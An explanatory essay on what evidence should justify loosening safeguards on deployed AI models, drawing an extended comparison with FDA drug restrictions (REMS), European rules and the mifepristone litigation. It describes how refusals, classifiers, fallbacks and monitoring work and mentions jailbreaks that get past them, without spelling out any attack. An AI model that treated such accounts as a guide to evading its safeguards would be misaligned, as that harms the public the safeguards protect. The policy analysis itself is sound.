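# What evidence should justify relaxing a safeguard on a deployed AI system

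## AI safeguards and drug-safety restrictions

An AI safeguard is a restriction on what a deployed AI system will do, or for whom. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, or may withhold sexual role play from accounts that probably belong to teenagers. Relaxing a safeguard means letting through requests or users that it previously stopped. Developers often do this after release because the safeguard blocks too much legitimate work, costs too much or no longer seems necessary. Drug regulators have faced a similar decision for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require that only specially certified doctors prescribe a risky drug, and it may have to decide years later whether patients still need that protection.

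People usually ask to loosen a restriction when no disaster has occurred under it, and they often have good reasons. But the absence of a disaster could mean either that the safeguard is preventing a real danger or that the danger never existed.

A year without incidents is little evidence of whether a safeguard is needed. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would contribute to one serious incident a year on average without the safeguard, and that the safeguard prevents 95% of them. If incidents arrive independently, the chance of a year without one is about 95%, compared with 100% if the danger never existed. Someone who began the year thinking these two possibilities equally likely should end it about 51% confident that there was no danger. The quiet year doesn't show that the safeguard works either, because a useless safeguard against a danger that causes an incident once every twenty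 years on average would also give a quiet year about 95% of the time.

This problem is acute for AI developers because they put some of their most important safeguards in place without having seen any harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes how several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added those safeguards because they were uncertain about the risk, and a year without incidents does little to reduce that uncertainty. The review describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Someone deciding whether to relax a safeguard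 can likewise keep a useless restriction indefinitely or drop a useful one because nothing has happened.

### Kinds of AI safeguard

A trained refusal is built into the model during training, when the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. In adversarial training, the developer also exposes the model to known jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) so that it learns to resist them. Loosening a trained refusal means retraining the model, which can change other behaviour too.

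A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it identifies as restricted. It is comparatively easy to loosen because the developer can adjust it without changing the main model. A system can also respond to a block with a fallback, passing the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. When the biology classifier is triggered, Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities, answers instead. A mistaken block then does less harm, because the user gets a worse answer rather than none.

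Other safeguards depend on who is asking, such as age gates, which add restrictions for users who are probably minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains how ChatGPT estimates age from how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, usage patterns and the age the user gave. Users who are estimated to be under 18 get less graphic violence, less sexual or violent role play and fewer depictions of self-harm. When the age estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer setting, and an adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking service.

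Access tiers work in the opposite direction by loosening safeguards for people whose identity or profession the developer has checked, an arrangement known as trusted access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* describes three levels. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders get the same model with more precise safeguards. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised offensive work such as penetration testing, subject to stronger verification and account controls.

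Developers monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across a user's activity, often after the model has answered, and can cut off people who misuse the system. This monitoring can catch a user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and asks about each in a separate conversation, which a classifier that judges one request at a time can miss. However, Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to detect and that enforcement can inadvertently hinder useful safety research.

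Developers generally stack these measures. In a post about preparing its Astra model for release, OpenAI describes layers of trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Stacking complicates any relaxation, because the harm from loosening one layer depends on how much the others would catch. The relevant measure is the safeguard's incremental effect, which is the harm it prevents that the other protections would not prevent on their own.

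### Retuning, narrowing, replacing and removing

Retuning is the smallest change. The developer keeps the rule about what to block but moves the classifier's threshold for blocking. Suppose 100,000 biology requests arrive in a day and 100 are harmful. The classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score at or above the threshold. With invented but plausible error rates, two settings might compare as follows.

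| Threshold | False alarms (harmless requests blocked) | Misses (harmful requests let through) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (strict) | 9,990 of 99,900 | 2 of 100 |
| 0.6 (loose) | 999 of 99,900 | 10 of 100 |

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one allows 8,991 more harmless requests and 8 more harmful ones, a ratio of about 1,124 to 1. On these numbers, the relaxation is worthwhile only if allowing a harmful request does less than 1,124 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That is probably true for a filter on crude jokes, but it could be far from true for a filter on help with pathogens.

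At the strict setting, the classifier blocks 10,088 requests, of which 98 are harmful, so about 99% of its blocks are false alarms. That share is mostly due to how rare harmful requests are, so it does not by itself show that the threshold is wrong. Real developers also notice false alarms much more easily than misses, because people complain about false alarms, while a miss may look like any other conversation. Pressure to loosen the classifier will therefore tend to build even where the strict setting is correct. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones slip past.

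Narrowing a safeguard changes the rule itself so that it covers less. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to exempt benign uses, which it described in detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 now handles most questions about lab results or symptoms, while requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

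A narrower rule and a more accurate classifier both reduce the number of blocks, so they are easy to confuse. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the successor model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities with it, though not develop exploits for them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a decision that a whole category of work is acceptable. Justifying that decision requires evidence about what people could do with the newly permitted help, which error rates do not provide.

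Replacing one kind of safeguard with another may or may not loosen anything. At launch, Anthropic deliberately weakened the help Fable 5 gave to some users who were building their own advanced AI models, without telling them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Researchers objected, and within days the company announced that it would switch to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, according to a second Fortune article (2026). Users now knew about the restriction, but the restricted requests still did not get Fable 5's full ability.

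Removal means dropping a safeguard entirely, for everyone or for a chosen group. Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. After a removal, the remaining safeguards must prevent harm on their own, so this option requires the most confidence that they can.

### How the FDA restricts a drug

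Drug regulation also has layers. The bottom layer is approval, which allows a company to sell a drug, in some cases only to patients with a doctor's prescription. An approved drug can still carry risks. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, cites the FDA's view that a product is safe if its benefits outweigh its harms for the intended population and use.

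A drug's label is its official prescribing information. FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) sets a different standard of evidence for each part of the label. A warning requires reasonable evidence, but not proof, that the drug causes the reaction. A contraindication, which identifies patients who should not take the drug, requires a risk that clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The FDA accepts anticipated reactions as grounds if data such as animal studies or experience with related drugs support them, but it excludes "theoretical possibilities". Several of the AI safeguards of 2025 rested on a failure to rule danger out, which is weaker evidence than the FDA would want for a contraindication. That does not make them mistakes, since the feared harm was far larger.

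A boxed warning puts a drug's most serious risks in bold print in a prominent box so that doctors consider them before prescribing. The FDA uses it mainly for reactions that are severe relative to the drug's benefit, for serious reactions that careful use can prevent or reduce, and for drugs approved only with restrictions on use. *Boxed Warnings and Other FDA Communication Tools*, an article in *American Family Physician*, stresses that a boxed warning is not a contraindication, so doctors may still prescribe the drug. The article adds that the FDA more often imposes the warning after approval, once reports of harm have come in.

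When a label alone will not keep a drug's benefits above its risks, the FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. The lightest version only informs: doctors receive letters about the risk, and patients may get a Medication Guide to read. The strictest requirements are the elements to assure safe use, which oblige people to do something before or during treatment. FDA's *What's in a REMS?* lists six:

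- Doctors complete training or certification, and may have to agree to counsel or monitor their patients.
- Pharmacies and clinics obtain certification, and may have to check the doctor's certification and the patient's enrolment before dispensing.
- Patients receive the drug only in certain settings, such as hospitals with the staff and supplies to handle a particular reaction.
- Patients meet a safe-use condition first, for example a negative pregnancy test for a drug that causes birth defects.
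- Patients undergo monitoring, such as regular eye tests for a drug that can damage vision.
- Patients join a registry that follows them during treatment and sometimes afterwards.

These heavier programmes are common among REMS. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an account of the FDA's perspective for family doctors, counted about 75 programmes in late 2014, of which 39 included elements to assure safe use. Under *SOPP 8417* (2025), the FDA's internal procedure for biological products, staff will not approve a product without a REMS once they have found one necessary. The manufacturer must then report on whether the programme is meeting its goals, at a minimum after 18 months, three years and seven years, and must supply an "adequate rationale" with any change it proposes. RAPS quotes an assessment that the ability to adjust a REMS is one of the scheme's most powerful features,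 because it gives the regulator options besides leaving a drug on the market or taking it off.

Several of these measures have close AI counterparts. Certifying a doctor resembles verifying a security professional for trusted access, and patient monitoring resembles account monitoring. The pharmacist's check before dispensing is the closest match to a classifier, but a pharmacist can ask for a test result or look up an enrolment, while a classifier usually has little information beyond the text of a conversation.

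### Where drugs and AI models differ

A drug's active ingredient stays the same while it is on sale, so ten years of safety data describe the product that patients take today. AI models change within months. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, added a stricter cybersecurity classifier by the end of that month, narrowed the biology safeguards in August and was offering a successor, Fable 5.1, by September. On the minimum REMS timetable, the first assessment of a safeguard from that launch would be due in December 2027. Evidence about an old model may still be useful, but someone has to argue that it applies to the new one.

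Some AI users also attack the safeguard, and a classifier's miss rate can rise as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak and shares it. Patients and doctors sometimes evade drug restrictions, but studying a drug does not make its chemistry more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they describe how developers keep patching weaknesses while attackers keep finding new ones. The count of 10 misses at the loose setting in the table above might therefore hold only for the week of the test.

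An AI model can harm people who never used it. With most drugs, the person who runs the risk is also the person who hopes to benefit, and can discuss both with a doctor. There are important exceptions, since drugs can injure a fetus and people can pass on addictive pills, but the FDA still mainly weighs the risks and benefits to patients who take the drug. Before requiring a REMS, FDA staff must consider factors that include how many people are likely to use the drug, how serious their disease is and how much they are expected to benefit. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, few of the victims would have chosen the risk or gained from the model, and the number of users would be a poor guide to the number of people in danger.

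No regulator approves most changes to AI safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although some jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, but not prior approval of each change. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It later called for mandatory national requirements, which Congress had not passed.

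Governments can still intervene. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had built the stricter classifier, which Anthropic admits also blocks more harmless coding requests. Five weeks later, Anthropic then loosened a different safeguard by narrowing its biology restrictions. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, but its announcement doesn't mention approval from a regulator. A drug manufacturer would have needed the FDA's approval before making a major change to a REMS.

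## How a drug restriction is changed or removed

A manufacturer that wants to loosen a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) has to follow a written procedure. The procedure is based on section 355-1 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 2007 and has amended several times since. The statute specifies when the FDA can impose a REMS, when the manufacturer must report on it and who can propose a change, but not how much evidence a change needs. FDA guidance partly fills that gap with recommendations, but a company can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

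### The statutory tests and timetable

In judging whether a drug needs a REMS, the FDA must consider six factors:

- how many people are likely to use the drug
- how serious their disease is
- how much benefit they can expect
- how long treatment lasts
- how serious the known or potential adverse events are, and how often such events occur anyway in the same population
- whether the drug is a new molecular entity, meaning that the FDA has never approved its active ingredient before

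The statute does not weight these factors, so two reviewers could agree on all six and still disagree about the REMS. The assessment of some factors can also change while the drug is on sale. Doctors may prescribe it to far more people than expected, or a feared reaction may turn out to be no more common in patients than in similar people who never took the drug.

The FDA must meet a stricter test to require elements to assure safe use. The drug must be effective but associated with a serious adverse event, such as death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. The FDA must also determine that it could not approve the drug without the restrictions, or would otherwise withdraw it. The restrictions must be in proportion to the specific risk on the label and must not unduly burden patients' access, especially for people with life-threatening diseases or difficulty reaching health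 care.

An individual REMS can require more assessments than the three usually listed, at 18 months, three years and seven years. The FDA may end the assessments after three years if it determines that the drug's serious risks "have been adequately identified and assessed and are being adequately managed". But the U.S. Code makes that power "subject to" the requirement for a seventh-year assessment, so on a strict reading the FDA can cancel the other remaining assessments but not that one.

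The restrictions continue after the assessments end, and nothing in the statute makes a REMS expire. Patients could therefore still need a blood test before every prescription when nobody is required to report on a schedule whether the test does any good. The FDA can still demand an assessment if it thinks the REMS may need changing, and a manufacturer must submit one when it seeks approval for a new use of the drug. Each assessment must report how far the programme is meeting each of its goals, or whether a goal or requirement should change.

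The manufacturer can propose a change at any time. The FDA can also order the manufacturer to propose one, normally within 120 days, and two of its grounds for doing so matter here. It can act to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, or to minimise the burden of the REMS on the health care system. (Congress added a narrower ground in 2019, which lets the FDA accommodate generic drugs that run a different but comparable programme.)

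Since 2012, the FDA has been able to order a REMS loosened to reduce the burden it imposes, without finding that the drug has become any safer. The statute does not specify how much added risk a given reduction in burden can justify. Presumably the drug's benefits must still outweigh its risks after the change, since ensuring this is the purpose of a REMS. But if they outweigh the risks by a wide margin, the FDA could accept a slightly smaller margin in return for much less paperwork. If the FDA misses its deadline for deciding on a proposal, the existing REMS stays in force, so delay favours the restriction regardless of which side should bear the burden of proof.

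### Three classes of change

How long a change takes depends on its class. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a guidance document on modifying these programmes, classifies changes by how much they affect either the information about the drug's risks and safe use or what doctors, patients and others must do.

| Class | Effect | Example | When it can start | FDA's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
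| Revision | None | Correcting a typing error in a form | When the FDA receives it | No decision needed |
| Minor modification | Limited | Letting doctors enrol online as well as on paper, with the same certification requirements | 30 days after the FDA receives it | 60 days |
| Major modification | Substantial | Changing how often patients need a laboratory test | Only after approval | 180 days |

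A company can use a minor modification for a month before the FDA decides on it, but the modification is not final until that decision. The FDA aims to tell a company within 14 days if it has misclassified a change, which limits what a company can gain by calling a major change minor. If a company submits changes of different classes together, the longest deadline applies to all of them.

Major modifications include removing a drug's REMS, removing a single requirement, changing a goal, and dropping the statement in which a doctor confirms understanding the risk. Adding any of these things is also a major modification, so a manufacturer generally has to wait for approval to tighten a REMS as well as to loosen it. Companies can issue urgent warnings faster through the drug's label, where in some circumstances they can add newly acquired safety information as soon as the FDA receives their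 submission. Once the FDA has approved the new label wording, it has 60 days to review a REMS change that only copies that wording into the REMS.

Like the FDA, AI developers could classify a change by its effect on people rather than the size of the edit. The FDA counts a change in how often patients need a test as major, even though the rule about testing stays in place. Similarly, moving a classifier's threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 would be a major change, even though an engineer might alter only one number. Rewording the message shown to blocked users would usually be a revision.

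The FDA's internal procedure for biological products, SOPP 8417, outlines the review during the 180 days. Staff from the product office and the safety-monitoring office review the proposal separately and meet around the third month. By the fourth month they present it to a working group that oversees safety decisions across the whole centre. If the proposal changes a goal, or adds or removes a requirement, a clinical reviewer must also write a separate memorandum, and the FDA's lawyers must clear it if the programme has elements to assure safe use. When the agency eliminates a REMS, it issues a public safety communication at the same time.

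### What an adequate rationale contains

According to the FDA, when a company proposes a minor or major change to a REMS, its adequate rationale may explain why the change is necessary and how it could affect the way the REMS addresses the serious risk, patients' access to the drug, and the burden on health care. The company can also include other supporting evidence or data.

Suppose a drug can damage the liver, so pharmacists may dispense it only after a weekly blood test. The manufacturer wants to make the test monthly. It might argue that the damage develops over several months, estimate how many cases a monthly test would catch too late, and show how many patients stop taking the drug because they cannot get to a clinic every week. The estimate of late-caught cases is the hardest to produce and matters most to safety, but the FDA's guidance on what makes a rationale adequate doesn't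 require it. The guidance lists only what a rationale "may include", and it specifies no type of study, sample size or acceptable increase in harm.

Before 2012, a company had to submit a full REMS assessment with a proposed modification. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act replaced that requirement with one for an adequate rationale. This was sensible for small changes, such as fixing an enrolment form, which shouldn't require a survey of thousands of doctors. But it also gave companies more choice about what to show. An assessment has to address every goal of the programme, including those it is failing to meet, while a company can focus its rationale on the data that favour the proposal. The scheduled assessments partly make up for this, and a company can cite one from the previous 18 months as its rationale if the data support the change.

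Some changes need less justification. When the FDA has ordered a modification, the company does not have to justify it again unless its proposal differs from the order. When a change follows from new safety wording on the label, the company only has to say so. For a new use of the drug, however, the company must evaluate how the balance of benefit and risk will differ for the new patients and whether the current REMS can manage any unexpected risks.

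The FDA also recommends that every submission include a table listing each change to the REMS since the original approval. Reviewers can then notice when several small relaxations have added up to a large one. Such a record would be even more useful for an AI developer that adjusts its classifiers every few weeks.

### Linking requirements to measurable goals

REMS programmes have often collected data that are of little help in deciding whether to keep them. In 2018, the FDA examined whether established methods for evaluating public health programmes could improve REMS assessments. The areas it identified for improvement included measures of health outcomes and measures of whether safe practices had become routine enough for the REMS to end. The FDA's *REMS Logic Model* (2024) is meant to build these measurements into programmes from the start, but it is a draft guidance that the agency still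 marks as not for implementation.

A logic model is a chain of reasoning from a problem to the result a programme is supposed to achieve. For the invented liver drug, the chain could run as follows:

1. The problem is that doctors forget to order blood tests, so they discover liver damage late.
2. The goal is to detect damage before it becomes severe.
3. The requirement is that pharmacists check for a recent test result before dispensing.
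4. The outputs show whether the programme is operating, for example how many pharmacies have enrolled.
5. The outcome is the change in behaviour, here the share of patients who have their tests on time.
6. The impact is the effect on health, measured by the rate of severe liver damage.

The manufacturer and the FDA should agree in advance on a key performance indicator, similar to the main endpoint in a clinical trial, and on a threshold for success. In this example, the threshold might be that 95% of patients have their tests on time. The number of enrolled pharmacies would be a poor indicator, because every pharmacy could enrol and still fail to check. An AI developer that reports how many requests its classifier blocked is also measuring an output, which shows that the classifier is running but gives little evidence of whether anyone is safer.

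Setting the threshold is difficult because the FDA requires many REMS programmes when it first approves a drug. In those cases there is no earlier period without the REMS to compare against, so the manufacturer has to extrapolate from clinical trials, published research or similar drugs. AI safeguards introduced with a new model have the same problem.

For someone thinking of removing a restriction, the most useful part of the draft is its comparison of the performance indicator with the health impact. If both are good, the REMS may be working, or something else may be producing the result. The FDA accepts that evidence that other protections are sufficient, or that safe habits would persist without the programme, may support eliminating it. Good results alone neither justify removing a REMS nor prove that it is needed. The FDA faced this ambiguity with the antipsychotic clozapine before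 ending the drug's REMS in 2025.

The case for removing a programme can be stronger when patients do well even though the programme misses its target. If only 60% of patients taking the liver drug have their tests on time and severe damage is still very rare, the tests may be unnecessary. The FDA notes that the REMS may instead not be working as designed and need repair, or that the indicator may measure the wrong thing. Doctors may also be skipping the test mainly for patients they correctly judge to be at low risk, in which case the good results are little evidence that other patients can safely go without it.

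By the same reasoning, a quiet year for an AI safeguard can be more informative if the safeguard turns out to have been weak. In the earlier example, with one expected incident a year and a safeguard that prevented 95% of them, a quiet year left the probability of no danger at about 51%. If the developer discovers that the safeguard was stopping only 20% of incidents, the chance of a quiet year under a real danger falls to about 45%, and the probability of no danger rises to about 69%. The safeguard's failure accidentally tested the system with less protection. The resulting evidence is much better than the original, but still far too weak to justify removing protection against a catastrophe.

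The draft calls for a re-evaluation of the REMS when the health impact is worrying, even if the programme has met its target. If patients continue to be harmed despite the target being met, the programme's design may be wrong or the health data may be unreliable.

PhRMA, the drug companies' trade group, objected that several of the draft's recommendations were overly broad and that it was unclear whether they applied to existing programmes, as RAPS reported. The FDA's Gerald Dal Pan told a meeting that the model was "a way of thinking" and not a template, according to RAPS (2024). That flexibility makes the draft easier to apply to very different drugs, but it also lets a company follow the model faithfully and still choose a threshold that is too easy to meet.

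### The European rules

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks many of the same questions but puts more emphasis on the harm that restrictions can do. Its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI*, whose current revision took effect on August 6, 2024, distinguishes routine from additional risk minimisation measures. Routine measures include the official product information, the package leaflet, pack sizes and prescription-only status. Additional measures range from patient cards and checklists to controls on who may prescribe or dispense the drug. Regulators should require these only where they are necessary to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks. The EMA expects routine measures to be enough for most risks and reserves full control programmes for rare situations.

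For important risks, regulators should ask the company to study whether the measures work. The EMA suggests an initial evaluation within 12 to 24 months and an overall one within four years, while the three American assessments are spread over seven years. The company must set its indicators of success before the studies begin. The studies should also be designed to show whether a measure can be discontinued.

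Regulators can also ask these studies to look for unintended outcomes. Patients may switch to a drug that is less safe for them, or go untreated even though an alternative exists. Doctors may also withhold the drug from people the restriction was never meant to cover, which the guideline calls a spill-over effect. These outcomes are the medical equivalents of a safeguard's false alarms and their consequences. An AI developer that followed the European approach would count the harmless requests its safeguard blocks and try to find out what those users did next. Some might give up, and others might turn to a model with weaker safeguards.

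Any proposal to amend, discontinue or add a measure should come with a rationale and "the underlying evidence or other relevant information". The last phrase is almost as open-ended as the American wording, but the EMA gives a fuller list of what to weigh. The list includes how robust the evaluation studies were, whether the people who responded to them were representative, and how the people who caused a measure to miss its threshold differ from the others. The last point applies directly to the liver drug, where it matters a great deal which 40% of patients missed their tests.

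In Europe, discontinuing a measure may require a new study of what happens without it. In the United States, the scheduled REMS assessments end when the REMS does, and the FDA has to rely on its other powers to monitor the drug and require studies. The European approach seems better suited to a restriction whose effect nobody could measure while it was in place, since removing it may provide the first real comparison.

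The EMA has also given a clearer answer to PhRMA's question about old programmes. Its revised guidance does not immediately apply to existing measures. When a company amends one, regulators should apply the new approach if it would probably make the measure more effective without making it unfamiliar to the doctors and patients already using it.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

Reviewing each major change separately would be slow for AI. If Anthropic had proposed a change on the day it launched Fable 5 and needed a 180-day review, the deadline would have been December 6, 2026, well after the successor model arrived. The FDA has developed a different procedure for medical devices that contain AI, which also change quickly.

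A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise planned modifications as part of the original marketing application, so the manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new application for each one, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

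A manufacturer of software that looks for tumours in lung scans might expect hospitals to buy new scanners and want to retrain the software on the images they produce. The plan could specify where the new images will come from, which separate set of scans the retrained software must be tested on and how many tumours it may miss. The manufacturer can release the new version under the plan only if it passes, and the plan does not permit changing the software to look for a different disease. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties and identifies when a modification still requires a new submission.

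The FDA has been widening the range of products these plans can cover. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final guidance covers AI-enabled software in general, while the draft covered only machine learning. According to King & Spalding, the FDA also published another draft in August 2024 that would extend such plans to devices without AI.

Such a plan would be useful for AI safeguards mainly because reviewers judge the test before anyone knows the result. A developer under pressure from frustrated users could not choose whichever benchmark makes the looser setting look safe. For the biology classifier in the earlier table, a plan might permit any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 if the classifier misses no more than a stated share of harmful requests in a specified test. The developer could retune within that range in days.

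Such a plan would suit retuning a safeguard better than narrowing it, since error rates alone cannot justify permitting a whole new category of questions. Unlike new scanners, new jailbreaks can also make the test out of date, so a plan for an AI safeguard would need to require testing against fresh attacks at each change.

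## Who has to prove what

A plan agreed in advance can settle which test a relaxation must pass. Most relaxations have no such plan, and the evidence is often compatible with both safety and serious harm. The same evidence can then lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether the default is to keep the restriction until someone shows that it is unnecessary or to let it lapse unless someone shows that it is still needed.

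Under US drug law, a manufacturer has to justify any proposal to loosen a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), but a REMS is lawful only if the drug needs it. In *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Ballou, a federal judge in Virginia, called a REMS an extraordinary measure and noted that only 73 of more than 20,000 approved drugs have one. Elements to assure safe use, which are restrictions a REMS can include, must also be in line with those on other drugs with similar serious risks.

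The first default applies day to day, because a REMS has no expiry date. The second applies when the FDA formally reviews a programme or someone challenges it in court, because the agency then needs a reason for each restriction it keeps.

### The case for each default

The best argument for keeping a restriction by default is that some harms are irreversible. A developer can still drop an unnecessary safeguard six months later, but it may be unable to repair the damage from dropping a necessary one. The FDA takes a similar view of drugs. According to *FDA's Recent Guidance on REMS* (2019), a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, a sufficiently severe or irreversible risk can justify a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) even for a drug that treats a life-threatening disease.

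Commercial pressure is another reason to make the company that proposes relaxing a safeguard justify the change. The company gains from extra sales or happier users, while other people may bear most of the harm. It also usually holds the data and chooses which tests to run. It has a reason to collect good evidence if it must justify the change, but a reason not to if safeguards lapse whenever evidence for keeping them is missing.

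Missing data can also be the reason for a restriction. The FDA may require a REMS for a new active ingredient partly because it is uncertain about a serious risk. If uncertainty justified the restriction, it would be odd to lift the restriction while the uncertainty is just as great.

But that last argument can keep a restriction in place forever. If pharmacists never dispense a drug without a blood test, nobody learns what happens without one. A restriction can also become unnecessary as doctors learn to manage a risk or developers add better protections elsewhere. Few people have an incentive to notice, because officials may be blamed for the next injury if they remove a restriction but are rarely blamed for keeping one.

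Meanwhile, some people go without help. A patient who cannot reach a certified clinic doesn't appear in a database of drug injuries, and a vaccine researcher whose question triggers a biology classifier doesn't appear in a list of AI incidents. These losses can be irreversible too, as when a patient misses the period in which a treatment works. Blocked users can't see a developer's logs or test its model without the safeguard, so requiring them to prove that a restriction is unnecessary would in effect make it permanent.

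It seems right to keep a restriction by default when the possible harm is enormous and permanent, and to let it lapse when the harm is small and easy to repair. Most safeguards fall in between.

### A rule for how much proof to demand

The FDA has no published formula for weighing the six statutory factors it uses to decide whether a drug needs a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). *When a REMS is Necessary* (Brennan, 2019) reports that commenters asked the agency to explain how it weighs them. The final guidance still left the agency to decide their relative weight case by case.

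A simple rule is to relax a safeguard if

B > U × L

where B is the expected benefit of the relaxation per year, U is the upper bound on the number of incidents it would add per year, and L is the loss from one incident that nobody can repair afterwards. U is the highest number still reasonably compatible with the evidence, such as the top of a 95% confidence interval. It is not the best estimate. Dividing B by L gives the break-even number of incidents, and the evidence has to push U below it.

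Suppose loosening a safeguard would bring benefits worth $1 million a year and, based on tests, would add an estimated 0 to 50 incidents a year. Whether this evidence justifies the change depends on the kind of incident.

| One incident | Loss nobody can repair | Break-even number per year | Is an upper bound of 50 low enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $10,000 fraud, of which the bank recovers $9,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
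| A $10,000 fraud with nothing recovered | $10,000 | 100 | Yes |
| A permanent injury | $500,000 | 2 | No |
| A catastrophe | $10 billion | 0.0001 | No |

The two frauds are equally severe at first, but the irreversible one requires an upper bound ten times lower. The bound of 50 incidents a year would have to fall by a factor of 25 for the injury. For the catastrophe, it would have to fall by a factor of 500,000, to one incident in 10,000 years. No ordinary test could directly show a rate that low, so the developer would need another kind of argument, such as showing that the model cannot provide the dangerous help at all.

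The default matters only when the evidence can't show whether the added incidents would exceed the break-even number. For the frauds, the evidence already rules that out, so the safeguard can be relaxed under either default. For the injury, the true number could be above or below the break-even number of 2. Neither side can prove its case, so the safeguard stays under the first default and lapses under the second.

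The rule compares an average benefit with a near-worst-case harm, so it will sometimes reject changes that would do more good than harm on average. For mild harms, a developer could reasonably use the best estimate of both. The caution is easier to defend for severe harms, because the estimates often come from the company that wants the change, and attackers may find weaknesses that the tests missed. The upper bound on harm also falls as evidence accumulates, so a developer can justify relaxing the safeguard by studying the problem.

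The dollar values are a bigger weakness. People disagree about what value to put on an injury, and even more about what value to put on a blocked answer. Under the rule they at least have to state these values, so it is easier to see where they disagree.

### What the FDA changed for mifepristone

Lawsuits have tested both defaults for mifepristone, a drug that patients take with misoprostol to end an early pregnancy. Opponents of abortion have sued the FDA for loosening restrictions on the drug, and abortion providers have sued it for keeping some of them.

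The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 with three main restrictions. Prescribers had to certify their qualifications, patients had to receive the drug in person in certain health care settings, and patients had to sign an agreement form. These restrictions later became a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), about 5.6 million women in the United States used the drug for abortion between September 2000 and June 2022. The FDA has loosened the restrictions in three main steps.

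| Year | What the FDA loosened | What it kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Raised the limit from 49 to 70 days of pregnancy, let nurse practitioners and some other non-physicians prescribe, cut in-person visits from three to one, changed the dosing, and ended prescribers' duty to report non-fatal adverse events | Kept all three main restrictions |
| 2021 | Stopped enforcing in-person dispensing during the pandemic, then decided to remove the requirement permanently | Kept prescriber certification and the patient form |
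| 2023 | Formally removed in-person dispensing, which allowed certified pharmacies to send the drug by mail | Kept prescriber certification and the patient form, and added pharmacy certification |

In 2022, doctors and medical organisations opposed to abortion challenged mifepristone's 2000 approval and the later relaxations. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2023) ruled that they had challenged the approval too late, but that they were likely to win against the 2016 and 2021 decisions. This preliminary ruling concerned whether the FDA had considered the right questions and explained its answers, as the Administrative Procedure Act requires. The court did not find that mifepristone was unsafe in general.

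### The cumulative effect of several changes

The Fifth Circuit's first criticism was that the FDA had not considered the combined effect of the 2016 changes. The agency had studies of individual changes, and some trials covered several at once, but it admitted that none covered all of them. The FDA and Danco, which makes the brand-name drug, argued that the law does not require a study that exactly matches the conditions in which patients will use a drug. The court agreed, but said the FDA should at least have acknowledged the question, decided whether its evidence answered it, and explained why.

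In *The Fifth Circuit's mifepristone opinion is wrong, part 2*, the lawyer Unikowsky objected that the court rolled back all the changes because no study had examined them together, even though the FDA had evidence on particular ones, such as prescribing by non-physicians. This is a reasonable objection to the remedy, since the lack of a combined study may be a poor reason to reverse a change that has strong independent support.

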